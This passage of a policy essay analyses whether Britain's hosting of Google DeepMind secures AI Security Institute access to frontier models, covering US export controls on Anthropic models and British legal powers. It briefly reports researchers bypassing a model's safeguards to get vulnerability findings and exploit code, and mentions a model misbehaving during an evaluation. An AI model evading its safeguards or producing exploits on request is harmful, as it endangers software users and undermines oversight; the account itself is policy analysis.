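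Commercial interest is the best explanation for the timing, but it is hard to test. Companies seem to share a model when doing so costs them little and gives them something to announce. They seem less willing when a rival is close behind and testing might delay a launch. Clark's remark in 2024 and Google's conduct in March 2025 both fit this pattern, but almost any conduct would, because sharing can be attributed to publicity and not sharing to haste. A proper test would require knowing how much each delay would have cost, and only the companies know that.

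AISI's skill and Britain's alliances are the same for all three companies, so location could explain any difference in the access they gave. Among the models in the table whose timing is known, AISI had early access to two of three from Google DeepMind and six of seven from the San Francisco companies.

These numbers are far too small to show that the local lab is less generous. If Google had sent Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI a few weeks earlier, it would have scored three out of three and looked more generous than the labs abroad. The sample is also skewed, because companies announce early access and tend not to mention its absence. The Gemini models with unknown timing could change the result completely. Counting models also ignores the depth of access, so a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts the same as a month with another model.

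Whatever the count, hosting the lab isn't necessary for early access, because AISI can get it from companies with headquarters elsewhere. It isn't sufficient either, as Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Hosting may still make early access more likely, and it probably did in AISI's first months, when Britain had little else to offer. Since late 2024 there has been no clear sign that it does.

The British government could settle much of this by publishing when AISI received each model and what kind of access it had. A parliamentary question in January 2026 assumed that Google DeepMind had given early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel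 Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

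## What happens when the parent's government steps in

The British government can keep the list of models AISI tests private, but it doesn't fully control which models are on it. Twice in 2026 the American government acted to limit British access to frontier models. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that British organisations were already using. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Google was not the obvious target either time, so what these cases imply for Google DeepMind depends on whether the American government's reasons and legal powers would also extend to it.

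### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic and OpenAI had already updated their older testing agreements with CAISI when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between the government and the whole industry on releasing frontier models. The order calls for a framework giving the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

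In early August, the White House finalised its framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration has declined to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell what happens if a company refuses testing or a model does badly.

If American officials used their full thirty-day head start, they could finish several rounds of testing before AISI began. The order doesn't take any model away from Britain, but ten days after Trump signed it, his commerce secretary used a different power that did.

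### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

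At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. An is-informed letter is a notice to one named company that it needs a licence for a given export. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

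American export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the US. The letter therefore covered both a hospital in Leeds and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the company read it this way.

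The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running. US officials may have wanted this outcome. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that they meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the danger, not to target Britain or Europe.

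Anthropic thought the danger was slight. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same attack code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with Kimi K2.7 could check part of it. The company also complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

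AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. That gave Britain early knowledge of the model but did not protect its access when the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

### Why treating use as an export was new

The Commerce Department cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The act's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

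Commerce has regularly sent is-informed letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person in every country, including allies. Mayer Brown says in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that there was no precedent for using those grounds so broadly.

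It was also unclear whether Anthropic had been exporting anything. An export normally crosses a border, but the rules also cover a "deemed export", which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. If an American company shows a secret chip design to a Chinese engineer in California, the law can treat this as sending the design to China.

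A chatbot user sends a request and gets an answer without receiving the model's weights, code or architecture. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, took the view in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

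Commerce's best counter-argument is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing so. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak and compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. BIS has also said that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it.

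The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, in which a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This could cover an explanation of how to build a weapon, but Lutnick's letter placed its controls on the models themselves and didn't identify any such item.

The legal case against the letter is therefore strong for ordinary users but much weaker for employees who handle the weights, because the essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights probably releases technology.

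One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later without conceding that it had done so. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that the letter had not needed a review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Even a good legal argument would not have kept the models running in Britain that weekend, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite disagreeing with it.

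### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had his officials spend the weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Administration officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone.

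The refusal is weaker evidence about Britain's standing than it might seem. If officials wanted the model offline while they examined it, exempting any country would have defeated the purpose. An exemption would also have been hard to carry out, since the company couldn't identify Americans and so couldn't have identified Britons either. Still, Britain got its access back no earlier than other countries, despite an intelligence alliance, a respected testing institute and the prime minister's personal attention. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state which produces frontier models can withdraw them "without regard to alliances".

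British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had already built Fable into their work. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that if such bans became frequent, British companies building on American models would always be a step behind. Narayan said the ban showed why Britain needed more AI capability of its own.

American organisations got Mythos back first. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the approved group as major American firms and government agencies. The controls on Fable stayed in place. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights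 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the partners were vetted. OpenAI was responding to a request rather than an export order. Lawfare's analysis calls the combination of voluntary reviews and export controls a licensing system in practice.

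Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Britain had been without it for less than three weeks. Mythos stayed with American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for partners elsewhere. The ban affected security as well as business, since it had also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

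Anthropic had meanwhile added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the American government expanded early access to major new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Washington therefore had better access after the dispute than before it, while Britain regained roughly the access it had lost.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

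Anthropic kept working with AISI that summer. AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even while only selected American organisations could use it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI also ran simulated attacks with Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's report on that model.

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September, AISI had not received the model. The first reports attributed this to Anthropic. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, says that Anthropic declined to submit the model although it had given access to similar American organisations. Ruberry's (2026) *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* also says that Anthropic "declined".

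Politico gave a different explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official said the policy was justified "because they're American companies" and applied to every new frontier model. Stan writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

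The two explanations are consistent if Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because the White House had asked it to. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and the company's launch announcement said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" on wider access. "Declined" would then accurately describe what AISI saw but omit the reason. Some coverage kept the earlier framing after Politico's story. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called it the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

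Nobody has published the date of the request. If it came after 1 September, Anthropic made its first decision alone. A possible reason is that one of its models had misbehaved during an AISI evaluation, which led Anthropic to pause some outside hacking tests. The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with AISI's summer tests, unless American officials had finished with those models first. Most likely, the US government made the request and Anthropic complied, though the company declined to comment to Politico.

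No one has reported that the request was legally binding, but it didn't need to be. Lutnick had shown in June what he could do to a company that displeased him, and his second letter reserved the right to do it again. Anthropic was also relying on the government's goodwill to expand access to Mythos.

Some analysts thought this was only the beginning. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank in London, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, didn't have Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

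### The October reversal

McBride's prediction looked too gloomy within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request after private lobbying by Narayan, whom the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promoted to the cabinet. The British government confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

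British lobbying seems to have worked in October after failing in June. The October request was easier to grant, since a few dozen testers at a friendly government institute pose much less risk than millions of foreign users. AISI's findings are also useful to American officials. Washington may also have been changing its mind about AI safety generally. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

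When a reporter asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

There is some evidence that he was right. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published two days later of the models' technical report, lists a section on testing by AISI. So AISI probably had access before the release, and very soon after it at the latest. The section is in the chapter on alignment (whether a model acts as its makers intend), and hacking has a separate chapter, so this doesn't show that AISI could again run the kind of test that worried Washington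 most. It is less clear whether OpenAI has sent AISI a new model since the reversal.

### Whether either measure covered Google DeepMind

Lutnick addressed the June letter to Anthropic and named only Anthropic's models, so Gemini remained as available in Britain as before. These letters are private, so Google could have received its own, but nothing in the public record suggests that it did. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether he had sent, or planned to send, equivalent letters to other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

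Nothing suggests that Google DeepMind's London headquarters was the reason Google did not receive a letter. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, did not receive one either. Just Security notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a grudge because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Google was on much better terms with the Pentagon, having agreed in April to let it use Gemini on classified networks. If the suspicion is correct, that agreement, which many of the London staff opposed, did more to protect Gemini in June than their presence in London.

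It is harder to tell which labs the September request covered. Politico and Bloomberg, which both had official sources, named OpenAI and Anthropic. So did a Reuters report that Deccan Chronicle published as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). But when Reuters summarised the Telegraph's story about the reversal, it wrote of "developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic", so other developers may also have received the request.

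One account does include the London lab. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the Telegraph reported that Washington had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If so, AISI must have lost access to Google DeepMind's models too, and the request would have covered Google as well. But Butcher was summarising another outlet's story and may have been listing the labs that AISI normally works with. Earlier that summer, the Reuters journalist Sandle had named the same three companies among those giving AISI early access.

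The White House probably made its request only to OpenAI and Anthropic, but its stated reason would apply equally to Google, which is also American. An official who believed the policy covered every new frontier model would have no reason to exempt Gemini just because some of its engineers work at King's Cross in London.

Google had a major model nearly ready at the time, since the model card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated the day after Britain announced the reversal. The public record doesn't show whether Google gave AISI that model in September or made it wait. If AISI got the model in September, Britain's local lab was cooperating while at least one lab in San Francisco held back, which would be the best evidence so far that hosting a lab helps in a dispute. If Google made AISI wait, hosting the lab didn't help Britain when it needed access. The British government could settle the question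 by publishing the date AISI received the model.

### If Google received the same letter

Suppose Lutnick sent Google a letter about a new Gemini model with the same wording as Anthropic's. Google would have the same trouble checking its customers' nationality, so it would probably switch the model off for the public everywhere, at least at first. It would also need a licence to send new copies of the weights to its British data centres. Sending them would be an export in the ordinary sense because the file itself would leave the United States, so Google couldn't rely on the legal doubts about remote use.

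Google could sort employees more easily than customers, because it knows each employee's nationality and where they work. Within a day, it could close the accounts of everyone the letter covered.

| Employee | Access to the model without a licence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen in Mountain View | Yes | Neither the person nor the place is foreign |
| British citizen in Mountain View with permanent residence | Yes | Permanent residents are not foreign persons |
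| British citizen in Mountain View on a temporary work visa | No | Deemed export |
| British citizen in London | No | Foreign person in a foreign country |
| American citizen in London | Probably not | The letter also covers sending the model abroad |

Almost everyone in the London office would therefore lose access, while many of their colleagues in California would keep it. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the lab's British company and Google's research contractor, would also count as a foreign person because it is not incorporated in the United States. Google would need a licence to share its model with that company.

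The strength of any legal challenge by the London staff would depend on their jobs. Engineers who only send requests to the model through internal tools could argue, like outside customers, that nothing is released to them. Those who work directly with the weights or the training code would have a much weaker argument. A court could therefore rule that the public may use Gemini in Britain and still leave some of the people who built it without access.

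The staff could still work on anything the letter didn't name, such as older versions of Gemini or AlphaFold, just as Anthropic's other models stayed available in June. The staff could probably also send ideas and code to California, since American export controls apply to what leaves the United States. But they might not be allowed to see how their changes affected the restricted model's performance, which would make it hard to improve. Whether the restrictions covered the next Gemini during training would depend on how Lutnick described the restricted models.

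A ban like this might not last long. Anthropic's foreign employees got their access back after two weeks, before any foreign customer did, and Google could argue that locking out over a thousand people in London was holding back an American company in its race with China. But Lutnick would need to word the exemption carefully. His June exemption covered "Anthropic's foreign national employees", and the people at King's Cross work for various Alphabet companies, so an exemption that named only Google's employees might miss some of them.

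Even the possibility of such a letter could do Britain some harm. A company that wants to be sure of finishing its next model has a reason to give the essential jobs to American citizens and permanent residents working in the United States. Google began moving Gemini's leaders to California before June and has not connected the move with export controls, but the June letter made it riskier to move the work back.

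Even a broad exemption for staff would do little to give the British state access. AISI is also a foreign person, and employees allowed to use a model for Google's work could not share it with AISI without a separate licence. AISI's testers could be unable to query the new Gemini even while hundreds of people nearby were legally working on it.

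## What the host state can compel or bargain for

Britain has legal powers over the people and companies at King's Cross, whatever an American licence allows them to do. Parliament can create new powers, within a day in a crisis. But it wrote most of the existing ones to deal with takeovers, arms exports, natural disasters and spying, and they are more useful for stopping a company from doing something than for making it share a model. Sharing Gemini would usually require people and machines in California.

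### The National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review deals that might threaten national security. Ministers can block a deal, attach conditions or force the buyer to sell. Buyers need advance approval for deals in 17 sensitive fields, including some kinds of AI, and ministers can review other deals afterwards.

Ministers cannot use the Act to review Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, seven years before the Act was passed. It covers only deals that closed on or after 12 November 2020, and ministers normally have five years to call one in.

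Whether a British government can undo a foreign takeover depends partly on when the takeover happened. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, took control of a chip factory in Newport, South Wales, in July 2021, and in November 2022 ministers ordered it to sell at least 86 per cent of the business. If Google had bought DeepMind in 2021, a British government could in principle have ordered Google to sell it.

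The Act also covers assets, including source code, algorithms and other ideas with economic value. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. Official guidance treats reorganisations within a group as possible acquisitions, so if DeepMind Technologies Limited, the lab's British company, signed over its rights in some training code to another Alphabet company in America, ministers could review that transfer too.

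Ministers would have to find that this particular transfer put national security at risk, and their order would have to be proportionate to the risk. They might require the company to keep a copy of the code in Britain or let officials inspect it. They could hardly use a transfer of code to demand Gemini's weights, which may never have belonged to the British company. They would be in a much better position if Alphabet sold the lab, because they could then try to make testing or technical access a condition of approval.

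### Export controls

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers require a licence for sending sensitive goods or technology abroad, including by email or over a network. Ministers could use the Act to do to Google roughly what Howard Lutnick did to Anthropic in June 2026, but they would probably have to add frontier AI weights or training methods to the control lists first. Google's London staff would then need a British licence to send the listed code or files to California.

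Export controls would not give the British state access to anything. They would keep some of the lab's new work in Britain, where the lab has few computers to test it on. The Act also protects ordinary scientific communication unless interfering with it is necessary, so ministers would have trouble stopping researchers from discussing their ideas with colleagues abroad. Ministers could forbid Google from taking a copy of Gemini out of a British data centre, but Google could delete that copy, since deletion is not an export.

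Such a control would be useful mainly as a threat. Google could avoid most of it by giving important work to people outside Britain, which it has already begun to do for other reasons.

### Emergency powers

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers their widest powers. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the country's security, they can make regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. The regulations can allow officials to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them, though ministers can make new ones.

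This test requires more than the loss of a chatbot. An AI-enabled attack that shut down hospitals might meet it if the best defensive model were running in a data centre outside London and Google had orders from Washington to turn it off. Ministers could then seize the machines and order Google's British staff to hand over the decryption keys.

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the only existing power that could, in theory, give the public services an independent copy of Gemini. But the British staff may not have the keys, and the maximum penalty the regulations can set for refusing is three months in prison. An engineer who did have the keys might risk a much longer sentence under American export law by complying. The government did not use Part 2 even during the pandemic, so nobody knows how the courts would treat such an order.

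The government has used older powers to requisition foreign-bound assets. In 1982 it took over the liners Canberra and QE2 to carry troops to the Falkland Islands. Those ships were complete, and any competent crew could sail them without access credentials from their owners, which a requisitioned AI system might require.

Even in peacetime, the Patents Act 1977 also lets government departments use a patented invention for public purposes without the owner's consent, as long as they pay for it. A state project could therefore use training methods that DeepMind has patented in Britain. But patents are public documents, and the lab's most valuable know-how is probably in unpublished code and experimental records.

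### Investigatory powers

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs how British police and intelligence agencies intercept messages and hack into devices. Ministers can order a telecommunications operator, a term that probably covers Google, to stay technically able to help with surveillance. They can also order an operator in Britain to provide services or facilities to an intelligence agency in the interests of national security. A minister might try to use this power to keep Gemini available to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, during a dispute. The courts have never considered such a use. Google's British companies could also comply only as long as the model kept working.

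Hacking warrants under the Act also allow an agency to obtain messages and "any other information" from a device. Read literally, that phrase could include model weights on a server in Britain. A minister and a judicial commissioner would both have to agree that the hacking was necessary and proportionate. Agencies must also keep copying and sharing to a minimum, so the health service, for example, could not expect to use a stolen copy of Gemini to manage appointments. Stealing an American company's weights would also endanger the intelligence alliance that Britain relies on.

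Apple's experience suggests that even a milder order would deprive local users of a product and draw in the company's home government. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into its most strongly encrypted cloud storage. Within weeks, Apple instead withdrew the encryption feature from British customers. American officials objected, and in August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped the demand. Britain reportedly issued another order soon afterwards, limited to British users.

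| Power | Whom ministers could order | Most they could order | Access it could give the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Parties to a new sale, transfer or licence | Block it, reverse it or attach conditions | Testing or technical access, as a condition of a future deal |
| Export Control Act 2002 | The lab's British companies and staff | Keep listed technology in Britain | None |
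| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Anyone in Britain, during an emergency | Hand over machines, files and keys | An independent copy in theory, a locked one in practice |
| Patents Act 1977 | Owners of British patents | Accept government use, for payment | None to Gemini |
| Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Telecommunications operators | Assist the intelligence agencies | Use by those agencies, if the courts allowed it |

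None of these powers lets the government decide what Google trains next or gives AISI a right to test a model before release, although testing would be much easier to order than a copy of the weights.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Labour promised such a right before it took office. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, said he would "require" the leading AI companies to share their safety tests, according to TIME. By February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. Companies were by then voluntarily giving AISI unreleased models, which made a law look less urgent.

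The gap became more obvious after AISI missed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, describes the institute's access as "a system of patronage" that depends on American companies and perhaps on their government. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI, including that the state has no legal power to get access to models and no power to stop their deployment. It points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

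Andy Burnham's government has refused to make independent testing before release a legal duty, a position that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, set out to the BBC on 6 December. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, he feared that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials similarly worry that creating a regulator could end the early access AISI already has.

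The government can point to some success with persuasion. On 12 October, after weeks of talks with the labs and Washington, the AI minister told Parliament that AISI was testing Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Argon's model card is dated the next day, so AISI apparently had the model before release, but the minister didn't say whether it had arrived by September.

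Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee's report notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in America or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament can't order a company in California to send AISI a model, but it can forbid Google to sell an untested model to British customers. Google would then have to decide whether selling in Britain was worth having the model tested.

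The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The EU has binding rules on frontier models and Britain doesn't, yet the difference is only four percentage points, and other European laws may account for part of it. But the EU has a far larger market, so a company might accept rules there that it would reject from Britain alone.

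A testing law would also work better against informal American requests than against formal orders. The White House's request in September had no legal force. If British law had required AISI to test first, Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the White House that they would lose British customers by complying. But a company caught between a British testing law and a formal export order like the one in June would obey the American order and stop selling in Britain. Reynolds's fear fits the case of a formal order well, but the dispute that interrupted AISI's testing was over an informal request.

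Parliament would have to be careful about which models the law covered. A duty on models developed in Britain would fall mainly on Google DeepMind and give Google another reason to move that work abroad. If the duty applied to models sold in Britain, it would treat DeepMind and its San Francisco rivals alike, but any country with customers could pass the same law, so hosting the lab would add little to the state's power.

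### What the cyber bill might do

On 19 October the government also proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy and water. It described the amendment as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Consultation and detailed regulations would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

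Smith thinks the clause goes much further. If an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to do so, and punish it for refusing. This is an opponent's reading, and regulations could narrow it considerably. But if it is correct, ministers may get something close to the testing power that Reynolds says they don't want, at least for models that essential services use.

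The peers Beeban Kidron and Tim Clement-Jones had already proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions, mainly to make ministers say whether it covered large language models, according to the explanatory note published by UK Parliament. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

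Most of the other ideas around the bill involve keeping AI out or turning it off. Late amendments would let ministers restrict the use of risky technology suppliers in critical infrastructure (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*). In September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

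The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "last-resort" power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Peers also asked for an emergency "kill switch". *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) pairs this with a call for British firms to depend less on foreign technology. Such a switch could protect the country from a dangerous model, but it would not help a minister who fears losing access to Gemini.

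### Buying the lab back

The best-known suggestion that Britain should own DeepMind is still the one in Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay "AI nationalism", which the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) quotes. Hogarth raised the idea of the lab as "some kind of independent entity" only as a question, without a price or a plan. He later became the first chair of the government taskforce that turned into AISI, and no British government seems to have taken up the idea.

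Parliament could pass a law nationalising DeepMind Technologies Limited, and would normally have to pay compensation. The state would gain little, because the company owns almost no machinery and doesn't employ its own workforce. Alphabet would presumably stop paying for the research. The government would then have to find about £1.3 billion a year, more than two and a half times the entire budget of the Sovereign AI Unit, plus the cost of renting frontier clusters.

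A nationalisation law could name Google's other British companies too, and transfer the staff's contracts to the state. The staff could still resign, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have London offices, would want to hire them.

An agreed sale makes more sense, because Google could include a copy of Gemini, the code and a few years of computing power. But Google has spent years merging the lab into the rest of the company, and its researchers now work on the product Google most needs. Alphabet and the Treasury would probably be unable to agree on a price.

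### Seizing control: Nexperia and British Steel

Two European governments took control of Chinese-owned companies in 2025 without buying them. Both cases are useful comparisons for Google DeepMind because the owners were foreign and the governments acted within days.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law for securing scarce goods to give itself a veto over important decisions at Nexperia, the chipmaker that once owned the Newport factory. The government feared that Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under independent management.

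But Nexperia made most of its chips in Europe and sent about 70 per cent of them to China, where a plant in Dongguan cut and packaged them. On 4 October the Chinese government banned exports from that plant. Carmakers around the world ran short of simple, cheap chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow some exports again in November, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. The court's measures stayed in force, so the Dutch state kept the owner away from the European half of the company, but that half couldn't supply finished chips without China.

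Google DeepMind's situation is discouragingly similar to Nexperia's. Britain has researchers, as the Netherlands had a head office and Europe had chip factories, but the owner's country has what turns their work into a usable product. Britain's position would in some ways be worse. Nexperia's Dongguan plant needed European wafers, so each side could hurt the other, whereas Google has thousands of engineers elsewhere who could continue work on Gemini. Google can also close accounts in minutes, while Chinese officials had to stop physical shipments. American officials had encouraged the Dutch, telling them that replacing the chief executive would probably help Nexperia escape new American trade restrictions. Britain, by contrast, would be acting against an American company, perhaps in defiance of an American order.

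The government had more success with British Steel. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was losing £700,000 a day and planned to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that made steel from iron ore. A blast furnace that cools down may never work again, and Jingye had stopped buying enough raw material. Parliament held a special sitting on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The Act let ministers direct how the company used its plant and staff, and enter the site by force if necessary. Officials found coal and iron ore elsewhere, and the furnaces stayed lit. Jingye remained the legal owner, though the government was now paying to keep the plant going.

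Ministers kept the Scunthorpe furnaces running because nearly everything they needed was either on site or for sale on the world market. The workers already knew how to run the furnaces and wanted to keep their jobs. Jingye, the plant's Chinese owner, could not shut the furnaces down remotely, and it had already wanted to stop making steel there.

Google DeepMind differs from the Scunthorpe steelworks on almost every point. The closest equivalent to a furnace is a British data centre running one of the Flash models. Ministers could keep its electricity on, but they couldn't buy decryption keys, login systems or software updates from another supplier, as they could with coal. Google would also fight to keep control, and an engineer could shut the model down remotely before Parliament passed a law, even if that took only a day. To repeat what it did at Scunthorpe, the government would need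 an unlocked model on machines under its control before the dispute began. A seized model would also fall behind the frontier within months, whereas an old furnace can still make usable steel.

### What Britain can bargain with

Since force would achieve so little, Britain has to get most of its access by negotiating. The country has many things Google wants, including customers, electricity, building permits and visas. But British law makes these hard to trade for access to a model, because a public body can use a power only for the purposes Parliament intended. If a minister or regulator punished Google in one area for being unhelpful in another, Google could ask a court to overturn the decision.

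Under competition law, for example, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in online search in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for how Google treats its customers and rivals. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The authority left the Gemini assistant out of the decision at the time but included the AI answers in Google's search results. The authority could one day make Google treat competing AI companies more fairly, but it could not order Google to give AISI longer to test a model.

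Planning powers have the same limits. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025, as part of a promised £5 billion of British investment over two years. A council can make the developer of such a site pay for roads or reduce noise, but it can't require early access to Gemini, because a planning condition must serve a planning purpose.

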